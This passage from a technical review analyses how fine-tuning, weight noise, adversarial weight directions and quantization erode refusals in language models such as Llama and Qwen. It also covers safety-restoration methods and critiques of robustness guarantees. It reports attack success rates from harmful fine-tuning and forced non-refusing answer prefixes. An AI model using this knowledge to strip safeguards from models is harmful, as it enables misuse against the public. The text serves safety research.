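Part of the reason may be that the loss is measured on harmful text from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, so it seems to reflect how well the model predicts such text rather than how likely it is to refuse. *DataShield* (2026) offers a related explanation. It analyzed activations in Llama 3 and found that, after fine-tuning on ordinary data, the model still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones internally but had become more inclined to comply. A model could therefore process harmful text much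 as before and still answer harmful requests.

The restoration method itself uses the curvature of one data group to protect it while changing another. The aim is to raise the loss on harmful text while letting the loss on the customer's data rise by at most 0.1. The update is

$$\Delta w=H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

where $H_{\text{retain}}$ is the Hessian for the customer's data and $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on harmful text. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian shrinks the step in directions where the customer's data are sharp and enlarges it where they are flat. Bach and colleagues approximate this inverse for the LoRA weights only, which takes about seven minutes per round on one GPU, and they use three rounds.

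This reduced the share of unsafe answers from 25.5 to 3.0 percent in Llama 3.1 and from 24.7 to 1.5 percent in Qwen 2.5. The restored Llama model was still easier to subvert than the original. When Bach and colleagues forced each answer to begin with four words or word fragments that did not refuse, the restored model complied with 63.0 percent of harmful requests, compared with 47.4 percent for the original.

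They also used VISAGE on four fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5:

| Training | Unsafe answers (%) | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 24.7 | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3 | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4 | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 1.5 | 56.1 |

The two measures again rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differ. SaLoRA, which keeps the fine-tuning away from features linked to safety, gives far fewer unsafe answers than Vaccine but scores only 3 points higher on VISAGE. The restored model gives only slightly fewer unsafe answers than SaLoRA but scores 24 points higher. The VISAGE score therefore depends on something besides the starting level of safety. Training all four versions further on the same new data would show whether that other factor is tolerance of fine-tuning, but Bach and colleagues did not do this.

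### What a chosen direction assumes

Testing with random noise doesn't require guessing what a future user will train on, which Peng and colleagues present as an advantage of VISAGE. But the noise changes the weights in ways that no training run would. Changing the weights in a chosen direction can expose a weakness that random noise almost always misses, but the result applies to future fine-tuning only if that fine-tuning moves the weights in a similar direction.

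*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) tests a version of this assumption. It identifies a set of directions in which the model's safety behaviour is most sharply curved, then measures how much of a fine-tuning update falls within them. In two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, this overlap separated dangerous datasets from safe ones when all the weights were trained, but there was no such clear relationship with LoRA. Using a set of directions is more realistic than using only the alignment direction, because harmful data can be perpendicular to that direction and still overlap with the set. However, the LoRA result shows that a weakness found under one method of fine-tuning may not predict damage under another.

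The straight line from the starting weights to the final weights is also a simplification. Training follows a curved path, so it never produces most of the models on that line. A model can stop refusing harmful requests early in training even if the models on the line stay safe for longer.

Held-out datasets can be used to test how well chosen directions generalize. A researcher could take a fine-tuning direction from Alpaca, measure how far each of 20 models can move along it before the model stops refusing harmful requests, and then fine-tune the same models on Dolly. If the models that tolerated the longest distance also kept the most refusals, a single direction would be informative about ordinary fine-tuning in general. Repeating the comparison with openly harmful data would show whether the ranking also holds against an attacker, whose data may move the weights in a quite different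 direction.

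## Random and worst-case directions compared in the same model

Fine-tuning and random noise change a model's weights by different distances as well as in different directions, so a fair comparison needs changes of equal length. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* by moving language models along random directions, the most damaging direction they could find, and the directions that fine-tuning takes. The paper appeared at ICLR as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2026), though the conference website lists it as *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, the title mentioned earlier.

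"Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models" reports basins along random directions for several abilities, including safety, for which Peng and colleagues had first reported one. Along the worst direction, performance collapsed. The paper also proves that a basin's width along random directions limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including a deliberate attack. The theorem is correct, but in a model with billions of weights it guarantees almost nothing at the distances that real fine-tuning covers.

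### Directions of equal length

To put different directions on one scale, each direction $d$ gets the length of a typical random vector. The altered weights are then

$$w(\alpha)=w+\alpha\,\sqrt n\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

In any direction, $\alpha$ is the root-mean-square change per weight, which for a random direction is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. For 7 billion weights, $\sqrt n$ is about 83,666, so $\alpha=0.003$ means a total distance $\alpha\sqrt n$ of about 251.

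For a fine-tuning curve, $d$ is the weights after training minus the weights before. The search for the worst direction has to use a loss, because a benchmark score stays constant under tiny weight changes and so has no useful gradient. As with the searches described earlier, this search may miss a worse direction.

On the common scale, the fine-tuning curves extend far past where the runs ended. One of the Alpaca runs ended at a distance of 3.14 from its starting weights, so the point at $\alpha=0.003$ on its curve is a model that has moved 80 times as far as the run did. Only the very beginning of such a curve covers fine-tuning that took place, and the rest is extrapolation.

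### Basins within basins

When the weights were changed in random directions, scores for safety, mathematics, general knowledge and coding stayed nearly constant up to some distance and then collapsed. Chen, Dong and colleagues interpret these plateaus as nested basins, with pretraining creating a wide one for basic abilities and fine-tuning creating narrower ones inside it for specific abilities, such as refusing harmful requests or solving mathematics problems. If they are right, moderate noise should produce a model that still writes well but has lost some of what it learned last. The fluent, compliant answer that Peng and colleagues got from a perturbed Llama 2 is an example.

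Larger models had wider plateaus, even though noise of a fixed standard deviation has a greater total length in a larger model. At $\alpha=0.003$, the length is 67 for 500 million weights and 251 for 7 billion. By the earlier formula for noise on every weight, the loss rises by about $\tfrac12\alpha^2\operatorname{tr}(H)$, so a basin twice as wide at the same rise in loss must have a quarter of the trace.

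However, a larger model can have a wider plateau without having a flatter landscape. It is usually better at answering benchmark questions, which gives it larger margins, and these can shrink more before an answer changes. Models of different sizes may also differ in typical weight size and length of pretraining, both of which affect noise tolerance.

Chen, Dong and colleagues report that the worst direction was sharp in every case and that greater model size brought no comparable protection. On the common scale, a worst-case curve can appear to drop immediately even if it starts with a small plateau. With one point plotted every 0.001 in $\alpha$, the first altered model is already 84 away from the original, whereas one adversarial fine-tuning run ended only 0.071 away, less than a thousandth of that distance.

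### Why an attack resembles the worst direction

Chen, Dong and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning moves in nearly the worst direction. The two-answer model from earlier shows why one would expect this. If $z$ is the margin in favour of refusing, the loss on the refusal is $\log(1+e^{-z})$ and the loss on the harmful answer is $\log(1+e^{z})$. A worst-case search climbs the first loss, and harmful fine-tuning descends the second:

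$$\nabla\log(1+e^{-z})=-\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}\nabla z,\qquad -\nabla\log(1+e^{z})=-\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\nabla z$$

For a single request, both steps point along $-\nabla z$ and differ only in length. At a margin of 6, the fine-tuning step is about 400 times as long as the other.

For a group of requests, the worst-case search and harmful fine-tuning follow different directions. The search looks for the largest refusal loss, so it gives the most weight to requests with low or negative margins, where that loss is steep, while fine-tuning gives the most weight to requests that the model still refuses firmly. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore lower the refusal rate faster than the worst-case search does.

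This also makes sense of how a model can survive random noise of length 251 and fail after a move of 0.071. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the loss that fine-tuning adds on earlier data as a product of distance and curvature. If the gradient on the earlier data is small and the weights move by $\Delta$,

$$L(w+\Delta)-L(w)\approx\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa(\Delta),\qquad \kappa(\Delta)=\frac{\Delta^{\top}H\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

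where $\kappa$ is the curvature along the direction of the move. Suppose the noise raises the loss on refusals by 0.1 and the adversarial run raises it by 1 (both figures are assumptions). The curvature is then about 0.0000032 on average and about 400 along the adversarial direction, a ratio of 125 million. Yet the curvatures in all 7 billion perpendicular directions add up to about 22,000, so the adversarial direction would account for less than 2 percent of the total. Nothing about the random test rules out a direction like that.

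Curvature may not be necessary to explain the rise in loss along the adversarial direction. The formula assumes a negligible slope, which is doubtful for refusals that the model has only partly learned. A constant slope of 14 along that direction would also raise the loss by 1 over a distance of 0.071.

### Why scores plateau and likelihood does not

When Chen, Dong and colleagues plotted likelihood instead of task scores, they got a smooth curve with no plateau or edge. This is because a task score depends only on whether the answer is right, while likelihood changes whenever the model's probabilities change.

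Suppose every question has one right answer, one wrong answer and a margin of 4, and random weight changes add normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to the margin. The model still ranks the right answer higher with probability $\Phi(4/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The average loss, measured as negative log-likelihood, depends on the whole distribution of margins. The last column of the table gives the probability that a 200-token answer contains no wrong token, if every token has a margin of 4 and the noise affects each one independently.

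| Noise in the margin, $s$ | Single-token answers still right (%) | Average loss per token | 200-token answers with no wrong token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.018 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.020 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.997 | 0.029 | 99.4 |
| 1.5 | 99.6 | 0.049 | 46 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 0.086 | 1 |

By $s=1$ the loss is 60 percent higher than at the start, but the model gets only about one in 30,000 single-token answers wrong. The loss then triples smoothly, while the score for long answers drops sharply from 99 percent to 1 percent.

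The edges of real plateaus should be less abrupt than the last column suggests, because a model can recover from an unexpected word and still reach the right result. The noise in neighbouring tokens is also unlikely to be independent. But the example shows that a plateau in a score is weak evidence of a flat loss landscape, and that its width depends on the test as well as the model. A coding task that requires 200 correct tokens could have a narrower plateau than a multiple-choice knowledge test, even if each token prediction were equally robust.

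The score is also the same for a model in the middle of a basin and a model close to its edge, so it gives no warning before the collapse. The loss on the same answers does give warning, and measuring it takes no more computation.

### The smoothing theorem

The theorem is about a smoothed score. Let $J(w)$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of questions answered correctly. Adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight and averaging gives

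$$J_\sigma(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[J(w+\varepsilon)\big]$$

If the smoothed score is $p$ at the original weights, then after any weight change $\delta$,

$$J_\sigma(w+\delta)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The bound depends on the length of the weight change but not on its direction, so it covers an attacker's fine-tuning as well as a harmless customer's. Researchers had earlier used the same inequality to certify image classifiers against small changes to pixels. Chen, Dong and colleagues also extend their result to changed inputs.

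The formula comes from the landscape that makes the move $\delta$ as damaging as possible, given that the smoothed score starts at $p$. In that landscape, the failures are at the weights whose probability increases by the largest factor when the noise is centred on $w+\delta$ instead of $w$. For normal noise, this factor depends only on a point's position along $\delta$, so the score drops from 1 to 0 in the direction of $\delta$, at a flat boundary perpendicular to it.

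If the smoothed score is $p$, the cliff is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the starting weights. Moving the weights by $\delta$ towards it reduces that distance by $\|\delta\|$, and the probability that the noisy weights stay on the near side then equals the right-hand side of the inequality. Since this landscape reaches the bound, a tighter bound would require more assumptions about the landscape.

For $\sigma=0.003$ and a smoothed score of 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, so the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 after a weight change of about $0.003 \times 1.28 = 0.0038$. It is 0.83 after a change of 0.001, 0.73 after 0.002, just under 0.5 after 0.004, and 0.02 after 0.01.

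The model in this example has 7 billion weights, and the noise has a length of 251, about 65,000 times the distance to the cliff. But the noise moves the weights very little along any one direction, so its component perpendicular to the cliff has a standard deviation of only 0.003.

The ratio of 65,000 is $\sqrt n/\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which doesn't depend on $\sigma$. Chen, Dong and colleagues see the theorem as a reason to enlarge basins. A wider basin increases the guaranteed distance and the noise that the model tolerates in the same proportion, so the distance remains the same tiny fraction of the noise. That fraction shrinks as models grow. The method is more useful for inputs because they have fewer dimensions. For an image made up of 150,000 numbers, the ratio would be only about 300.

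Estimating $p$ from a limited number of noisy models weakens the guarantee further. If 1,000 randomly drawn models all scored perfectly, one could be 95 percent confident that $p$ is at least 0.997. With $\sigma=0.003$, the guarantee would fall to 0.5 at a distance of 0.008. Ten million perfect draws would extend that distance only to 0.015.

Both sides of the inequality refer to averages over noisy copies of the model. A customer uses the fine-tuned model without added noise, and its score could be lower than the average. For the theorem's guarantee to apply, the company would have to add fresh noise to the fine-tuned weights, and even then the guarantee would cover only the average score.

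### Distances that fine-tuning covers

Chen, Dong and colleagues measured how far some fine-tuning runs moved the weights. The adversarial run moved them 0.071, about 18 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5. An Alpaca run moved them 3.14, more than 800 times that distance.

The paper gives more than one value of $\sigma$. It is 0.003 in the main text, but 0.01 and 0.03 also appear in an appendix. The choice makes little difference to the conclusion, even if one assumes a smoothed score of 0.9 in each case:

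| $\sigma$ | Length of the noise with 7 billion weights | Move at which the guarantee falls to 0.5 | Guaranteed score after a move of 0.071 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 251 | 0.004 | below $10^{-110}$ |
| 0.01 | 837 | 0.013 | 0.000000003 |
| 0.03 | 2,510 | 0.038 | 0.14 |

After a move of 3.14, the guaranteed score is practically zero for all three. Keeping the guarantee at 0.5 would require a $\sigma$ of 0.055 for the adversarial run and 2.45 for the Alpaca run. If a typical weight is about 0.02, as assumed earlier for a 7-billion-weight model, the noise would be almost three times the size of the weights for the adversarial run and more than a hundred times for the Alpaca run. No model could keep a score of 0.9 under the larger noise, and probably none could under the smaller. Even the 0.9 assumed in the last row is optimistic.

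The adversarial run moved the model a surprisingly short distance. The first AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves a model of this size by about 0.84, roughly twelve times as far as the whole run. The run therefore probably used a much lower learning rate or left most of the weights unchanged. An attacker with ordinary settings would move the model further, making the guarantee even less relevant.

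The bound describes the worst loss landscape consistent with the random test, so fine-tuning need not destroy what a model learned before. In real landscapes, the loss may rise far less in the directions fine-tuning takes. But if a model keeps its abilities after its weights move a distance of 3.14, the theorem does not explain why.

### Does noise bound the damage from harmless data?

Chen, Dong and colleagues' second claim covers longer distances but only benign fine-tuning, which they argue should preserve earlier abilities as long as it stays within the random basin. This follows from the theorem only if we also assume that harmless data push the weights in directions that behave roughly like random ones.

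The formula from Watts and colleagues shows that the claim doesn't need fine-tuning directions to be truly random, because a short distance can offset much sharper curvature. The Alpaca run moved 3.14, and the tolerated noise has a length of 251, which is 80 times as far. If the slope is negligible, the run does less damage than the noise as long as the curvature along its direction is less than about $80^2$, or 6,400, times the average. For the adversarial run, the limit is about 12.5 million times the average.

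Even so, the claim looks wrong for refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples removed most of Llama 3.1's refusals. How far that run moved the weights is unknown, but a short run at an ordinary learning rate is unlikely to have moved them as far as the noise these models tolerate. The claim is more plausible for general knowledge, because fitting everyday instructions requires little change to what the model knows.

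A direct test needs noise and fine-tuning at equal distances. Chen, Dong and colleagues have a table that lists results for both at a series of distances, but in different units. The noise levels are in multiples of 0.001 per weight, while the fine-tuning distances are in multiples of $0.00001\sqrt n$. A noise level listed as 1 therefore has a length of $0.001\sqrt n$, which is 100 times the fine-tuning distance listed as 1, so results in the same column are not for equal distances.

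With the units corrected, the table gives less support to the claim that fine-tuning and random noise have similar effects. For the model trained with AdamW, the results after Alpaca fine-tuning are nearly identical to those under noise. This could be a copying error, since two such different tests would not normally agree so closely. If the figures are right, fine-tuning did as much damage as random noise that moved the weights 100 times as far, so the curvature along the fine-tuning direction would be about 10,000 times the average over random directions.

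The noise could still serve as an upper limit in practice if fine-tuning always stops at less than a hundredth of the tolerated distance. But that limit comes from comparing the two empirically in one model, and it could be quite different for other data or for a model with another training history.

### Training with random noise

The same table tests a method for widening the basin. The Gaussian-augmented optimizer, or GO, adds normal noise to the weights before computing each gradient and then applies the update to the original weights:

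$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

GO uses SAM's update with a random perturbation in place of the gradient step, so it needs one gradient computation instead of two. On average it minimizes the loss under random noise, which penalizes average-case sharpness and hence the trace of the Hessian. A random noise test also measures average-case sharpness, so GO is expected to do well on it. Results under fine-tuning are more informative because fine-tuning is not part of GO's training.

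GO performed best at the largest distance tested, both under noise and after fine-tuning on each dataset. This is evidence that lower average sharpness can help against changes that are not random. It is also reasonable in theory, because when no curvature is negative, the top eigenvalue can't exceed the trace, so reducing the trace lowers the upper limit on curvature in every direction. But that limit can be very high, and in the example with a trace of 22,000, it would allow a direction 55 times as sharp as the adversarial one.

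Among the other methods, SAM and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), each with a setting of 0.1, did better than AdamW under noise but worse after fine-tuning. This reversal also appears with the other datasets, so it doesn't depend on the suspicious Alpaca results.

| Test | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | GO | SAM and dropout | AdamW |
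| Fine-tuning | GO | AdamW | SAM and dropout |

A developer who used the noise test to choose among these four methods would correctly pick GO. Without GO, the developer would pick SAM or dropout and end up with a model that loses more in fine-tuning than one trained with AdamW. Four methods are too few to estimate how often the noise test ranks methods correctly, but they show that it can fail.

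The poor result for SAM may reflect its setting. In a much larger set of experiments, with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs, Watts and colleagues found that SAM consistently reduced forgetting. They used a radius of 0.05, chosen in small-scale tests. Fine-tuning a model with 60 million weights on StarCoder, a collection of computer code, raised its loss on pretraining text by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM and by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW. Both optimizers used the learning rate that gave AdamW its lowest pretraining loss, which if anything favoured AdamW.

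Watts and colleagues also fine-tuned each model at many learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.01, and recorded its loss on the new task and on pretraining text. They could then compare how much two models had forgotten once both had learned the new task equally well.

Comparing models at equal distance can give the opposite answer from comparing them at equal learning. Suppose one model has half the curvature of another along its fine-tuning direction but must move twice as far to learn the same task. The first model forgets half as much at any given distance, but twice as much by the time both have learned the task, because forgetting grows with the square of the distance. Equal distance is the right condition for studying the shape of the landscape, but equal learning is closer to what a developer needs, since customers stop fine-tuning when the new task works. It would be useful to know whether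 GO keeps its lead at equal learning.

### The insecure-code direction

Chen, Dong and colleagues also plotted the landscape along the direction in which training on insecure code moves the model. Researchers study this kind of training because code with security flaws can make a model behave badly on requests unrelated to programming. Along this direction, the plateau for safety was narrower than the plateau for general knowledge, so over a range of distances the model was less safe but knew about as much as before.

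This comparison avoids the problem of separate worst directions by using a shared direction that training produces. The result fits the idea that safety is easier to lose than knowledge, and it shows why a developer can't rely on a general benchmark to detect a loss of safety.

One test of whether insecure code is particularly harmful to safety is to compare the ratio of the safety and knowledge plateau widths along the insecure-code direction with the same ratio under random noise. This is more informative than finding that the safety plateau is narrower, because if the safety basin lies inside the basic one, as Chen, Dong and colleagues propose, safety should fail first in most directions, including random ones. Suppose the safety plateau ends at $\alpha=0.002$ under random noise and the knowledge plateau at 0.004. If the edges along the insecure-code direction were at 0.0002 and 0.0004,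 that direction would be ten times as damaging to both abilities, with no special effect on safety. If they were at 0.00005 and 0.0004, it would damage safety disproportionately.

The widths also depend on how each ability is scored. A knowledge question may need only one correct token, whereas a safety test is scored on a whole answer, and the longer answer gives small errors more chances to change the result. Plotting the loss on refusals and on correct knowledge answers along the same direction would help separate this effect from a real difference in robustness, especially if the examples started with similar margins.

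## Longer pretraining, weight noise and quantization

Developers fine-tune almost every pretrained language model to follow instructions before anyone uses it, and many then quantize it to run on cheaper hardware. Both steps change the weights, so they provide a practical check on weight-noise tests. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared sensitivity to noise with damage from fine-tuning and concluded that longer pretraining makes models more fragile. Chen, Dong and colleagues report the opposite trend, in which the basin around a model's weights widens during pretraining.

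### The OLMo-1B checkpoints

OLMo-1B is an open model with about a billion weights, and its developers released copies saved at many points during pretraining. Springer and colleagues took six of these checkpoints, trained on 41 billion to 3.09 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions with preferred responses. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one that gave the best instruction-following.

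Before fine-tuning, scores always improved with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3.09 trillion tokens did worse than the 2.35-trillion one, by up to 3 percent on following instructions and about 2 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. It scored about the same as the 1.5-trillion checkpoint. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. When they fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images, performance on the new task kept improving with longer pretraining, but some general skills declined.

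The scores are averages over three fine-tuning runs, so chance variation in fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the decline. However, only one of the six checkpoints was trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens, the point where the decline is supposed to begin. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that this last checkpoint differed from the others in learning rate as well as token count, because the learning rate fell throughout pretraining.

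They found no such decline in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, whereas OLMo-1B was still improving at about 2,350. If the number of tokens per weight determines when the decline begins, a 7-billion-weight model would need more than 16 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

### Noise in small models

To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. The main results are for the 30-million-weight model.

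They added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the size of each layer's weights before training, so the noise was equally large however long a model had trained. They measured the resulting rise in perplexity, which is $e$ to the power of the average loss per token. The rise grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens.

Comparing perplexity increases between models with different starting losses can mislead, but here the bias understates the effect of longer pretraining. If noise raises the loss from $L$ to $L+r$, perplexity rises by $e^{L}(e^{r}-1)$. Longer pretraining lowers $L$, which on its own would make the rise in perplexity smaller. Since the rise grew, $r$ must have grown too.

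As pretraining continued, perplexity after adding noise to the weights first fell, because the model was improving faster than it was becoming sensitive to the noise, and then rose. With larger noise, the rise began after fewer tokens.

Curvature accounts for only part of this sensitivity. For small noise, the loss matched the quadratic estimate from the Hessian, but for larger noise it was substantially higher. The same was true along the line from a model to its fine-tuned version. The Hessian's trace or top eigenvalue at the trained weights would therefore have underestimated the damage.

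### Fixed and tuned learning rates

The next experiment replaced the noise with fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues found that the distance a model's weights moved was roughly proportional to the fine-tuning learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining, so models fine-tuned at the same learning rate moved nearly equal distances. At the same learning rate, fine-tuning on mathematics, code or question answering hurt performance on web text more the longer the model had been pretrained.

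The noise test predicted the direction of the trend in forgetting, but the token count alone would have predicted it equally well, because both kinds of damage rose with the number of tokens. A harder test would check whether, among models pretrained on the same number of tokens, the ones more sensitive to noise also forget more.

Developers usually tune the learning rate, so Springer and colleagues also chose the best one for each model and task. Long pretraining still eventually worsened performance on web text for four of the six tasks they highlight, and on the new task for two. For one task, a set of questions about social situations, it worsened neither. The outcome depends on how quickly the best learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. A developer can also choose a rate below the best one to limit forgetting, though the model then learns the new task less well.

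### Why learning more can make a model fragile

The theoretical account uses a network that multiplies its input by two $d\times d$ matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$. Pretraining fits their product to a target matrix with singular values $\sigma_1>\sigma_2>\dots>\sigma_d$, which represent features. Starting from very small weights, the network learns these features one at a time, strongest first, so it learns more of them with longer pretraining.

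Suppose the network has learned $n$ features, with the strength of each divided equally between the two matrices. Adding noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight gives an expected loss of

$$\sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2+2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i+d^3\gamma^4$$

The first term comes from features the network has not learned, and the second from noise acting through those it has. Learning feature $n$ removes $\sigma_n^2$ from the first term and adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ to the second, a net change of

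$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

With $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the threshold $2d\gamma^2$ is 2. Learning a feature of strength 10 lowers the loss under noise by 80, and one of strength 5 lowers it by 15, but one of strength 1 raises it by 1. The network learns the strong features first, so the loss under noise falls and then rises, as in the experiments. Each feature adds $4d\sigma_n$ to the trace of the Hessian, so fragility in this network is the same as average-case sharpness.

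For fine-tuning, the new task has the same features with different strengths $\tau_i$. Training moves each learned feature from $\sigma_i$ to $\tau_i$ and leaves the unlearned ones at zero. Having learned feature $n$ beforehand therefore changes the final loss on the pretraining task by

$$(\tau_n-\sigma_n)^2-\sigma_n^2$$

This is positive only if $\tau_n$ is more than twice $\sigma_n$. When $\sigma_n=1$ and $\tau_n=3$, the extra pretraining raises the final loss by 3. When $\tau_n=0$, the loss doesn't change, because the model forgets the feature but ends up no worse than if it had never learned it. Springer and colleagues describe overtraining as inevitable without regularization, but their theorem assumes that the new task needs all the weaker features at much greater strength than pretraining did. It is unclear how often real fine-tuning data meet that condition.

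Penalizing movement away from the pretrained model, with strength $\lambda$, divides the first term by $(1+\lambda)^2$. In the example, $\lambda=1$ reduces it from 4 to 1, and the extra pretraining no longer does any harm. The model then learns the new task less completely. (The formal theorem has the effect of $\lambda$ on the turning point reversed, but the informal version is correct.)

### Can both trends be right?

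The evidence for widening basins comes from a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Chen, Dong and colleagues plotted its loss landscape at several points in pretraining and saw the basin gradually widen. They suggest that continuing to train after the loss has stopped improving much could make a model more robust to fine-tuning. They cite the overtraining study as complementary work but do not discuss the disagreement.

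| | Springer and colleagues, noise test | Chen, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 30 million | 127 million |
| Pretraining tokens per weight | about 130 to 4,300 | up to about 160 |
| Learning rate when measured | zero for every model | whatever it was at that point in the run |
| Measure | rise in perplexity at fixed noise | width of the basin |

Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both models are tiny by current standards, but training length could. The GPT-2 run used about eight times the usual compute-optimal budget of 20 tokens per weight, so it ended roughly where the other noise test's range of training lengths begins. A basin could widen up to that point and narrow afterwards. Critical sharpness in OLMo-2 similarly fell early in pretraining and then rose.

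The learning rate is another strong candidate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* estimated sharpness at successive checkpoints of five language models by adding noise to the weights and measuring how far the predicted probabilities shifted. Sharpness rose when the learning rate fell. Fine-tuning changed SmolLM3-3B's internal representations by a constant amount until the pretraining learning rate began to fall, and by much more after that. Developers choose when the rate begins to fall, so the timing is evidence that the falling rate, and not the number of tokens, causes the sharpening.

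Chen, Dong and colleagues used the settings of nanoGPT, a public training program that by default lowers the learning rate over 600,000 steps, but their comparison of optimizers stopped after 40,000 steps. If they kept the default schedule and the basin plots come from a run of the same length, the learning rate was still about 99 percent of its peak when training ended, and the sharpening phase had not begun.

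The learning rate less easily explains the results for the small models of Springer and colleagues, because all of them finished training at a learning rate of zero. The time spent at low learning rates may be the missing factor. Watts and colleagues describe how sharpness tends to rise until it reaches a stability limit of about $2/\eta$ for a learning rate $\eta$. As $\eta$ approaches zero, this limit grows without bound, so sharpness can keep rising for as long as training continues. A run on 128 billion tokens spends 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as a run on 4 billion. Watts and colleagues provide some support for this explanation, as they found that larger pretraining learning rates and shorter decay periods both gave a better balance between learning and forgetting. A more direct test could train models at a constant rate for different lengths of time, then lower the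 rate over the same number of steps in each run.

The two measures can also disagree about the same models. Suppose the same noise raises the loss of a briefly trained model from 4.0 to 4.5 and that of a longer-trained one from 3.2 to 4.0. The longer-trained model is more sensitive if sensitivity is measured by the rise in loss. But it takes more noise to raise its loss to 4.5, so its basin looks wider if the basin's edge is defined as a fixed loss. Plotting the rise in loss for the GPT-2 checkpoints would show whether the disagreement is partly about definitions.

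### Rounding errors as a weight change

A 4-bit weight can take 16 values. Quantization programs commonly divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own grid, with a spacing $s$ that depends on the group's largest weight. Rounding to the nearest grid point moves a weight by at most $s/2$. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is $s/\sqrt{12}$. For weights between −0.06 and 0.06, the spacing is 0.008 and the standard deviation is about 0.0023, which is similar to the noise in the basin tests.

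If the errors behaved like independent noise, the expected rise in loss at a minimum would be

$$\frac{s^2}{24}\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

Removing one bit roughly doubles the spacing and so quadruples the predicted rise.

Rounding is deterministic, however, so quantizing a model twice in the same way gives the same result, while a noise test averages over many random draws. Rounding errors also vary in size between groups of weights, and some programs choose the rounding to preserve each layer's output, which makes it less harmful than noise of the same size.

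Rounding errors are also not the worst case. To first order, the most damaging errors all have the same sign as the gradient for their weight. Whether a weight rounds up or down depends on where it falls between two grid points, which is almost unrelated to the gradient. A worst-case test with a separate limit on every weight, like the one for the BERT models, would include the actual rounding errors but also vast numbers of more damaging combinations that quantization is very unlikely to produce.

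### Refusals after quantization

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured what quantization and noise do to refusals. They scored answers to harmful requests in three ways, using HarmBench's own classifier, the moderation model Llama Guard 3, and a search for standard refusal phrases. Activation noise changes the numbers passed between layers instead of the weights, and its size is a percentage of their normal variation. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

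| Change to the model | Perplexity | Attack success, HarmBench (%) | Llama Guard 3 (%) | No refusal phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
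| Activation noise, 8% | 12.3 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 23.7 |
| Activation noise, 12% | 22.3 | 23.3 | 62.7 | 56.0 |

(The weight-noise levels are probably multiples of 0.001, since a standard deviation of 1 would be about 50 times the size of a typical weight.)

Weight noise poorly predicted how much quantization would reduce safety. Level 1 noise raised perplexity more than 4-bit quantization did, and accuracy on general tasks was about equal, at 64.9 percent with the noise and 65.3 percent with 4-bit weights. Yet the attack success rate was 6 to 7 points higher with 4-bit weights by all three measures. The scores are consistent with a test of 300 requests, in which case each of these differences is about twice its standard error. Someone who chose the noise level to match the quantized model's perplexity would have underestimated the loss of refusals.

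In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, by contrast, rounding the weights to 4 bits did no measurable harm to refusals. The attack success rate by the HarmBench classifier was 29.7 percent before quantization and 27.7 percent after. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well made the model write nonsense, and perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232. Because the nonsense contained neither harmful help nor refusals, the attack success rate was 0 percent by the HarmBench classifier and 100 percent by the search for refusal phrases. It was 72.3 percent by Llama Guard 3.

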